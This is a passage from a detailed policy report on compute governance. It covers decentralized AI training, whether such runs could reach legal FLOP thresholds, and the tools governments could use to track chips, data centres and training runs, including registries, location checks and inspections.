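times as much compute as a centralized run for the same performance. Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate, since nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 copies. The 2026 DiLoCo paper reports that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, so the penalty may be smaller for large models.

This loss helps regulators who use a compute threshold, because the wasted operations still count towards it. A decentralized developer would therefore reach the threshold with a weaker model than a company with one data centre would.

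Memory limits who can take part. In DiLoCo and the methods derived from it, every participant holds a full copy of the model, so the model can be no larger than the participant with the least memory can hold. Cruz says eight B200s cost about $50 an hour, and argues that this excludes almost everyone from a run like Covenant-72B, even though joining requires no permission.

The alternative is to split the model across machines. In Orion-100B, 16 machines each held a few of the model's layers and passed their intermediate results to the next machine. A participant needed only one older A100 chip, which cost about $1.25 an hour. But these machines must communicate constantly, and even after Macrocosmos compressed each message 64-fold, training ran at about 65% of the speed it would have reached on chips in one place.

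Splitting training across machines becomes easier as models grow. If a developer doubles the width of a model's layers, the messages between machines double in size, but the computation for each message quadruples. Slow connections therefore hold back a large model less than a small one.

In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) gave each part of a model its own training goal, so that a machine could train one part without waiting for the others. On a small text-prediction task, the assembled model had a loss within about 3% of a normally trained model's. In their simulations, though, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time.

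### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at tasks, which a machine can do without communicating with any other. It downloads the current model, works on its tasks and sends back text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up only tens of kilobytes, while a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 64 gigabytes. The machines still have to download updated parameters, but Epoch AI notes that developers can let them keep working with a version two to five updates old while the next one arrives.

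Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, by starting from an existing Chinese model and having more than 800 machines around the world generate attempts at tasks. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the model's parameters. The ratio was this high partly because Prime Intellect discarded every group of attempts that all earned the same score, since the model could have learned nothing from comparing them.

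This matters more as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. Xiaomi spent 44% of its reinforcement learning budget on generating attempts, and a similar company could move that part to scattered machines while keeping pretraining in one place. The total FLOP would be the same, but the largest site would be smaller. But spreading the work still has drawbacks, and Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster.

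### Will decentralized runs reach the thresholds?

Covenant-72B used about 1/21 of the European compute threshold and about 1/210 of the American figure. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the largest frontier runs used about 1,000 times as much compute as decentralized runs. It found that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI concluded that this would not happen this decade.

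The legal thresholds are fixed, so decentralized projects could reach them much sooner. The 20-fold rate may be too high because it includes years when the projects were tiny and easy to outgrow. From INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 to Covenant-72B in March 2026, the record for decentralized training compute grew about eightfold, or roughly fivefold a year. The table projects growth from Covenant-72B at both rates.

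| Growth per year | Reaches 10^25 FLOP | Reaches 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | Spring 2027 | Around the end of 2027 |
| 5-fold | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |

At the faster rate, the record should have passed 4 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026. None of the decentralized runs described above comes near that, so the slower rate looks more realistic.

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It estimates that sending less data per exchange, as the Covenant team did, and overlapping the exchange with training would each allow much larger runs than INTELLECT-1. Assembling enough chips is harder. The world had the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and some are idle at any time, but the organisers of a run would have to persuade the owners to contribute them.

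Epoch AI used two earlier networks to gauge how large a decentralised training run could be. Folding@home used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, enough to cross the European threshold but not the American ones. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

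Reaching 10^26 FLOP therefore seems to require paying participants, and Covenant-72B provides a basis for estimating how much. Each participant processed about 12 million tokens per round, so 17 participants needed about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days, to complete the run. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour per participant, that comes to around $1.6 million. With the same efficiency, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $35 million and need roughly 360 participants of the same size to finish in 81 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $350 million and need roughly 3,600 participants to finish in the same time.

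Training is unlikely to be as efficient with so many copies. By Epoch AI's naive rule, 3,600 copies would waste about four-fifths of the compute, so a decentralized run of 10^26 FLOP would produce a model about as good as one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a single data centre. Anyone with $350 million would do better to rent or build a cluster, unless they couldn't or wanted to avoid notice. For this reason, Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet and leave it to smaller firms that specialise in it.

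Those firms benefit from better algorithms too, so a decentralized model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 should be considerably stronger than a centralized one trained with the same compute today. Epoch AI expects such models to trail the frontier by less than the gap in compute suggests. It also concludes that if governments depend on finding large data centres to enforce their rules, they cannot enforce them on any model that a decentralized network can train.

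## What can governments see of data centres and chips, at home and abroad?

Decentralized projects remain well below the legal thresholds, and the largest training runs still take place in big data centres. A government can look for those buildings and count the chips in them without asking the developer. It learns much more on its own territory, where it can demand records and send inspectors, than abroad. But even at home, it can't tell what the hardware is training just by finding it.

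### Satellite images and power demand

Epoch AI maintains a public database of large AI data centres. It finds sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then estimates their power and computing capacity using permits and company disclosures. In November 2025, the database covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Only three of those sites are in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that uses the data, attributes this to the limits of open sources. Intelligence agencies presumably have better images, but they have to make many of the same inferences.

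Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* illustrates those inferences at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Analysts judge that a building is operating from coloured smudges on the images, which indicate turning fans on its cooling towers, and in one case from cars parked outside. They estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, and its computing capacity from the power and the likely type of chip. They also assume that about 76% of the rack space is in use, a figure reported for the surrounding district. They estimate that the site's capacity doubled in August 2026 to the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, with 170 megawatts of power for the computing equipment. Even with sharp images, the capacity estimate will be wrong if the analysts have the wrong chip or occupancy rate.

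On the European Commission's assumptions about speed and utilisation, that capacity could reach the American threshold in

10^26 / (8.1 × 10^4 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5) ≈ 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or 29 days

Huawei's chips may achieve less than half their peak speed, so this figure is rough. The images also could not show whether the chips spent those 29 days on training. Epoch AI notes that companies may use the data centres it tracks to run experiments, train models or deploy them.

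Information about how chips are used usually has to come from people. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. They said DeepSeek intended to use the chips for inference and had no current plans to train on them. Satellite images could not have shown this, and DeepSeek could change its plans without altering the building.

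Power consumption gives a rough idea of how busy a site is. Large training runs draw a lot of power steadily for weeks, and utilities already meter it. But climate simulations and other heavy computing can look similar, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power data would lead to false alarms. A government watching for unusually large power users could also easily miss a run at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which needs only about 20 megawatts for 100 days on recent chips. The sites in Epoch AI's database range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000.

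### Cloud providers' records

A company that rents out chips knows much more about them than a satellite image can show. For billing, it already records which chips each customer uses, for how many hours, and how the chips are connected. An official with those records could calculate an upper limit on the customer's training compute.

The records can also help show what the chips are doing. In one set of tests cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software used signals such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The customers in those tests were not trying to mislead anyone, and researchers have not systematically tested the software on customers who are.

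Cloud providers could count each customer's chip-hours and alert a regulator as the total approached a threshold, without reading the customer's data or code. But one provider's records don't show what a customer does elsewhere, or what a developer does in data centres it owns.

### Chip sales and registries

Sales figures give the best idea of how much AI hardware exists. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI based this global total on financial reports and analysts' estimates, because companies often don't publish exact numbers. A global total is little help in working out who has the chips now.

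Individual chips are hard to follow after the sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips reach some customers through server makers, and others through a few large distributors and a worldwide network of small resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, has records of licence applications and export shipments, which show what left the country but usually not where the chips are today. One exception is a programme for approved foreign data centres, which must keep inventories and report to BIS twice a year.

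Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry listing each chip's serial number and owner. Starting with new chips would be easiest, because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips as of 2023. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those that companies have already sold. A registry that covered only new chips would leave out millions of older ones, which can still train models.

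### Location checks

A chip can help to prove where it is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time the reply takes sets a limit on the chip's distance from the server:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If a server sends a message to a chip and receives the reply five milliseconds later, the chip can be no more than 500 km away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

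Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with the price of the chips. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on one for its newer Blackwell chips. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

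The method works only when a chip is installed and online, so it can't track chips in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a capable adversary could falsify the results, and recommend combining location checks with a registry and inspections. Even a reliable check would show only where a chip was, and a chip in an approved data centre could still be used in an undeclared training run.

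### Which tools exist already

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Its summary lists eight as available now, at least in basic form. Most of these show who has hardware or let a government restrict access to it. The mechanisms that could prove how much training took place still need years of research.

| Means of observation | What it shows | What it misses | Readiness in April 2026 |
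|---|---|---|---|
| Power data and heat images | Large sites and roughly how busy they are | The kind of computing; smaller sites | Available for rough detection |
| Cloud providers' records | Customers, chip-hours and often the type of work | Privately owned hardware; work at other providers | Available |
| Trade data | Unusual flows of chips between countries | Individual chips and their use | Available |
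| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Older or smuggled chips | Near-term |
| Location checks | Roughly where a connected chip is | Chips that are offline; their use | Near-term |
| Physical inspections | Which chips are present; with enough access, what they run | Sites that inspectors don't know about or can't enter | Available |
| Operation counters in chips | How much computation a chip has performed | Older chips without a secure counter | Needs research |
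| Cryptographic proof of training | Whether a declared run took place as described | Runs that nobody declared | Needs research |

A secure operation counter would come closest to measuring the quantity the laws use. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, so they might not withstand tampering. The paper cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, governments could start relying on them sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

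For a cryptographic proof of training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals during the run. An inspector could then repeat short stretches of the run and check that each led from one copy to the next. Nobody has yet shown that such a method is both secure and efficient enough for frontier training.

### Inspections

Inspectors can compare serial numbers with official records and test whether the machines work, which no outside observer can do. With more access, they could examine what is running on the chips and question the staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely difficult to carry out unnoticed if inspectors worked alongside a laboratory's employees. That is plausible for a data centre the inspectors can enter freely, but not for one they don't know about.

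Nuclear inspections have had the same limitation. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before the early 1990s. The agency has since considered a wider range of information about each country.

Companies can also deceive inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that the scheme included misleading inspectors about equipment that had already left.

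Inspectors might not always need to travel. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS ask owners to send in a few chips, chosen at random by serial number, within a day or two. If 5% of a large stock had gone elsewhere, a request for 60 chips would have a good chance of including one that was missing:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Data centres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about nine of every 2,000 a year, so an occasional request should cause little disruption. But the proposal depends on a registry, which BIS doesn't have. The proposal would also only confirm that the chips were still in the right country, not show what the owner had used them for.

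Governments could probably combine these tools into a working system. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with serious effort, they could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years, partly by installing special verification hardware. This conclusion applies to governments that have agreed to let others check.

### An agreement built on registration and inspection

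*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal of this kind and one of the strictest. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The agreement would also prohibit using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

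The limit is a tenth of the European threshold and somewhat below the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, a near-frontier model in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose it because they do not expect models trained with less compute than this to be dangerous yet, and because it leaves some room for algorithms to improve. The limit would prohibit Marin's open research run of 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, while Covenant-72B would have needed approval.

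To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and move it into a registered facility. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and seek approval before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips, since the secure counters that might replace inspectors don't exist.

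The registration limit helps enforce the training limit. By the proposal's estimate, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so a single unregistered cluster would need nearly two years to reach the prohibited level. The registration limit is less effective if a developer can combine many small clusters. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) extrapolates from much smaller experiments to conclude that distributed training could exceed the existing thresholds on hardware below the proposed registration limits.

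Rahman rates a chip registry with location checks highest among the remedies, expecting it to be very effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Distributed training needs more chips for the same result, so a registry is more likely to reveal that some are missing. Rahman also rates whistleblower programmes highly against private groups, because a scattered operation needs more staff, any of whom could report it. These programmes would be less effective against states, whose employees are harder for a foreign government to reach or protect. Rahman rates short-notice inspections as moderately effective against both.

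The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in 2026, according to Rahman. The act would pay people who report violations of the chip export rules. Rahman wants a similar programme for reporting unauthorised training.

Distributed training would cause problems even without a strict international agreement. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn about "compute structuring", which means arranging a training run to stay under reporting limits. They also expect distributed training to be harder to detect and to spread advanced capabilities to more people. In a fully decentralized network, a government might find nobody who could shut down a dangerous model. But Kryś and colleagues stress that distributed training doesn't reduce the compute a model needs, so controls on chips would still matter. They add that decentralized projects could keep private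 data with its owners and prevent a few companies from controlling AI.

Scher and colleagues accept that the US and Chinese governments currently lack the political will for the proposed agreement. The agreement would also restrict AI research, because research would otherwise allow stronger models to be trained each year within a fixed compute limit. The proposal shows how much access governments would need to be confident that nobody was training above a threshold, and no existing law provides anything close to that access.

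### Chips made in China

American and European officials have much less access in China, and Chinese companies increasingly have their own supply of chips, though that supply is still small. In November 2026, the Horinger site had only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Epoch AI attributes much of the difference to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. It projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each unit of memory, and that advantage should grow to nine times by 2028. Multiplying these figures puts Huawei's output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028. These forecasts depend heavily on how much memory Huawei can obtain. If it smuggled in ten times its domestic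 supply in 2028, its output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's.

China has more AI hardware than Huawei's output suggests, because Chinese companies also own foreign chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites Epoch AI data putting China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11%, measured by electrical power. Its share of computing capacity is probably lower, since Chinese chips tend to do less computation per watt.

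It is less clear how much frontier training Chinese companies do on domestic chips. Epoch AI expects them to prefer Western chips for at least a few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

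China's chip shortage matters a good deal in its competition with American companies, but it does little to keep Chinese training runs below a fixed compute threshold. Even if Horinger's chips ran at half the efficiency assumed above, the site could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. American export controls can limit how many such runs China carries out, but they can't ensure that the US government finds out when one happens.

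### Smuggled chips

American prosecutors regularly uncover chip smuggling. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on chip security, reports that authorities arrested the owner of a California server business on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers with Nvidia chips went to China through Malaysia and Singapore. An earlier estimate was that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025.

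At about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $1 billion would buy 32,000 chips. On the same assumptions as before, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 73 days if they were all in one place. Smugglers probably charge more, and their customers may be scattered, so the real capacity is likely to be lower. Even so, smuggled chips could be enough to reach a fixed compute threshold even if they are a small share of the world total.

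The total amount of chip smuggling is very uncertain, because prosecutions and press reports cover only discovered cases. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a view that diversion is relatively small by most assessments. In the prosecutions described in *5G CATS*, investigators reconstructed events from shipping and payment records months or years later. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may leave no formal records.

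### Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips outside China. Beijing has told domestic technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations, Tom's Hardware reports, but H200 chips ordered by Chinese customers may be used only inside China. Companies that follow both rules have few legal ways to buy H200s. Nvidia said in its annual filing that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data centre market.

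These rules give Chinese developers a reason to train abroad, but there is little public data on how much they do. Training abroad is harder to measure than a chip factory's output because a data centre's owner may not be the company using it. Epoch AI's database lists both users and owners, but marks some entries as only "likely" or "speculative", according to Globaia.

A change in American export policy could quickly make overseas sites less important. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in 2025 that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Officials in Washington might then know how many chips had gone to China, but would still not know what Chinese companies trained on them.

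### What the law can require abroad, and what intelligence adds

A government can set conditions for companies that operate or sell in its territory. The EU AI Act, for example, applies to foreign developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they train them. The European Commission could therefore require a Chinese developer to report its training compute, but it has no right to enter a data centre in Inner Mongolia to check the figure. If a company used a model only inside China, the act would not normally require it to report.

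American export law reaches further because it still applies to chips after they leave the country. A foreign company that resells them illegally can face penalties, but Avellar and Grunewald think tracing such sales may be impractical unless other governments help, since investigators need access to the company's records and perhaps its premises. They also describe the US Bureau of Industry and Security as short of money and dependent on outdated technology. As of September 2026, they treated regulating cloud access under the export rules as a future possibility. A Chinese developer that rents chips in a third country may therefore leave no export record in its name.

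China's government has information that others lack. It requires developers to register models and submit them for testing, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But it doesn't have to share what it learns, and its rules may not require the compute figures that American and European officials want.

Intelligence agencies can fill some of these gaps. They can look for large purchases of chips and electrical equipment, follow payments, and recruit people who know what a laboratory is training. Rahman expects financial investigations to work well against private companies in market economies, where an operation costing hundreds of millions of dollars is hard to keep out of the accounts. These investigations are likely to work less well against a state that pays through its own institutions.

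Intelligence can make a government suspicious without giving it enough evidence to convince others. A government may also be unable to prove its own compliance. Barnett notes that governments might refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres, even if no prohibited training took place there. A rival would then have to rely on its own intelligence to judge what the chips inside were used for.

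## How long will compute still point to the most dangerous development?

Even a government that can't tell what a data centre is training can often find out who has the most chips. That may be enough to show where new dangers will appear first. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, but the developers with the most hardware can use the same improvements to build more capable models than any before. As long as those developers stay ahead, officials who watch them should learn of each new danger before it spreads.

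### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out this argument. They look at how much performance a developer gets for its money:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

A dollar buys more computation as hardware gets cheaper, and the amount it buys had been doubling about every two years. Better algorithms also get more performance from the same amount of computation. Together, these improvements can quickly cut the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

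Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can reach levels that nobody had reached before. Suppose a large company, a smaller company and an individual all benefit equally from better methods. The large company reaches a dangerous capability first, followed by the smaller company and then the individual, and by then the large company has moved well beyond it.

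The access effect matters for a legal threshold mainly when better algorithms cause it. Cheaper hardware lets more developers afford 10^26 FLOP, but the law covers them once they use that much compute. With better algorithms, they can reach the same capability using less compute and stay below the threshold.

A government can use the time between the leader's discovery and everyone else's to prepare. It can require the leader to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results. Developers can use the strongest models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Officials can also tighten control of physical inputs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA.

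How long this period lasts depends on the leader's advantage in compute and the speed of algorithmic progress. If a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, uses the same methods and never expands, it matches the leader's present model after

log k / log r years

where r is the yearly fall in the compute needed. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute needs 4.2 years if r is three, but only two years if r is ten. Faster progress leaves the leader just as far ahead in compute while giving the rest of the world half as long to prepare.

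The leading developers' spending on compute is still growing quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, puts Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so training budgets may be growing at a different rate. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, interviewed by Dwarkesh Patel in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. If he is right, officials would have very few developers to watch.

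### Where a lead in compute gives less protection

Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest investors addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". The qualification matters because a model that can help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon, can still do so after stronger models exist. Stronger models reduce the danger only if they favour the defender. They probably do in parts of cybersecurity, where a defender can repair a flaw before anyone uses it. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a somewhat weaker one.

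Some dangers may never appear at the frontier. DeepMind trained AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with about 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. Pilz and colleagues think similar specialised tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. They expect most dangerous capabilities to arise first in large general-purpose models, but governments that watched only the largest developers would miss the exceptions.

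The order of discovery also depends on the developers with the most compute having methods at least as good as everyone else's. Pilz and colleagues treat secret algorithms as a further advantage for the leaders, who can hire the best researchers. But suppose one company trains with 10^26 FLOP and another trains with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient. The second company has twice the effective compute, and an official who ranks the two by FLOP will watch the wrong one. If algorithmic efficiency improves between threefold and tenfold a year, a tenfold advantage is a lead of one to two years. That would be a large lead for one company, but companies now publish much less about their methods.

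The American threshold missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier. But Anthropic is one of the largest buyers of compute in the world, so a government that tracked who had the most chips would still have been watching it.

Without rigorous testing, the first developer to reach a dangerous capability might learn of it only after releasing the model, when malicious users could discover it too. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, or a foreign government steals them, the capability spreads at once to others who did not have to train the model, and the time to prepare disappears. Distillation can have a similar effect more slowly.

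Pilz and colleagues add that a leader's advantage does little for defence if nobody can control its models. A leader that slowed down to make its models safe might also lose part of its lead. During a long pause, the access effect would continue as long as research did, and more developers could build the model that the leaders had decided not to build.

### How governments could lose the option to restrain AI

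In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks whether governments could still impose a pause if they decided they wanted one. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. But his question also matters to governments that only want to slow or steer that development, because they would need many of the same tools.

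His model of restraint follows the agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed, which would limit training compute, monitor data centres and restrict research. People could keep using existing models. The plan works only while training a catastrophically dangerous model takes a large, monitored cluster, and while no model trained below the limit is that dangerous.

Barnett defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that can cause a catastrophe themselves, models that can substantially help to develop such a system, and models that somebody could modify to do either. A system that automates AI research would therefore count even if it could not directly harm anyone.

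Controlling how AI models are trained is much easier than controlling how they are used. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a handful can run it. The parameters of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. During training, a developer copies the model across many chips, so it could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor even small clusters.

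Barnett names 15 developments that could end the option of restraint and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | – | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Algorithmic progress; new methods and inference scaling | Distributed training; failure of research restrictions | – |
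| Dangerous models | Development; release; release of models that can sustain themselves without people | – | – |
| Politics | – | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Many of these developments make others worse. If governments lose track of chips, for example, better algorithms and distributed training become more dangerous because developers can use them on more hidden hardware. Most political obstacles look easier to overcome than technical ones, because a new government can accept inspectors, while researchers who know an efficient algorithm can't be made to forget it. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors in their nuclear arms treaties despite deep distrust.

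Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on AI research, perhaps with regular interviews of leading researchers. This might be feasible because few people can advance the frontier, but it would be much less feasible once AI systems could do the research themselves. Enforcing a training limit could therefore require governments to supervise research as well as chips, which many people would find harder to accept.

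He recommends five steps that governments could take before deciding on any pause:

1. Find existing chips and require new ones to report their location continuously. Small customers would mostly rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips.
2. Keep chip manufacturing concentrated by restricting exports of the equipment that factories need.
3. Pay for research into monitoring that can distinguish training from use and withstand attack by a state.
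4. Require AI companies to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protect employees who report wrongdoing. Governments could also place permanent inspectors inside the companies, as the American nuclear regulator does at power plants.
5. Begin talks between the United States and China, perhaps by exchanging the locations of large data centres.

Barnett describes the drawbacks as relatively small. That seems right for research and reporting, but less so for the restrictions on buying chips, which would leave small developers dependent on a few cloud companies. People have warned since the earliest proposals that compute governance could concentrate power.

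He gives no date for the window closing and no probability that it will. He argues that there are no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or can tell before training what a model will be able to do, and he concludes that governments should act early. This uncertainty is a good reason to take precautions with few downsides, but a weaker reason for a halt with large downsides, since the window could stay open for many years or could already have closed.

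### When would sixteen chips be enough?

A rough calculation can at least show how the remaining time depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-class chips unregistered. Suppose somebody runs 16 of them for a year at 40% of their peak speed:

16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, this cluster would need 500 years to reach it with today's methods. To fit the work into one year, algorithms have to become 500 times as efficient. That takes

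log 500 / log r years

where r is again the yearly fall in the compute needed. The table also shows a capability that takes less compute today, and a developer who hides 1,000 chips instead of 16.

| Compute needed today | Hidden chips | Gain needed | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 16 | 500-fold | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 16 | 50-fold | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
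| 10^26 FLOP | 1,000 | 8-fold | 1.9 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |

The table shows the time until a year-long run could begin, so the finished model would arrive up to a year later. These times don't depend much on the assumed chip speed. Scher and colleagues' own estimate, that 16 chips perform 10^22 FLOP in a week, is about two and a half times as high, and using it shortens the longest time in the table from 5.7 years to 4.8.

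The calculation leaves out several things that would probably give governments more time. Many innovations help small training runs less than large ones, as Davidson describes. The longest projections are therefore the least reliable, because they apply rates measured on larger runs to a very small one. The calculation also assumes that the owner of 16 chips knows the leading companies' methods and has equally good training data, but the companies keep much of both secret.

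Memory also limits what a small cluster can train. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes, and ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so they could hold a model of about 80 billion parameters. That is enough for a dense model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but far too little for a design like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses only some of them for each token. If future efficiency gains depend on such designs, developers with only 16 chips may not benefit from them. Barnett suggests exploiting this limit by capping the memory of unmonitored clusters.

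Other omitted factors would shorten the time that compute still points to the most dangerous development. A developer could start from a published model instead of training one from scratch, train its model on a stronger model's answers, combine several small clusters or run its chips for more than a year. AI systems that automate research could also speed up algorithmic progress.

The number of hidden chips may matter most. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, and 1,000 chips would be less than 0.2% of that. It is fair to assume that a small private group has sixteen hidden chips, but not that a state or a well-funded company trying to avoid inspection has so few.

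Scher and colleagues say their agreement might have to last "potentially decades", so even the 5.7 years in the first row is short by comparison. Without the research restrictions they also propose, the small clusters they leave unregistered would probably become a problem within the first decade.

### What Anthropic's figures mean for Plan A

Some plans would let the leading developers continue under supervision. The best known is Plan A, from *AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. They make all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leading developers. In a launch post also called *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say they are recommending the plan, not predicting it. In their scenario, superintelligence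 would arrive in 2030 without such a deal.

Publishing every algorithm would maximise the access effect, so the plan depends heavily on governments' control of the hardware. Governments would trace existing chips through customer records and move them to licensed data centres, which the other side could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the scenario's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of the chips. As for the rest, Rodriguez and Cox summarise the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the projects that everyone can see.

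The missing 1.5% is about 235,000 of the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they could together perform 10^26 operations in 12 days. They would probably be scattered among many owners, and China's government would help look for them unless it wanted to hide some itself. But the hidden chips might still be enough to train a model like today's, so Plan A relies on the performance effect, in which supervised developers stay far enough ahead to notice and counter whatever a covert project builds. This gives the least protection against old capabilities that remain dangerous.

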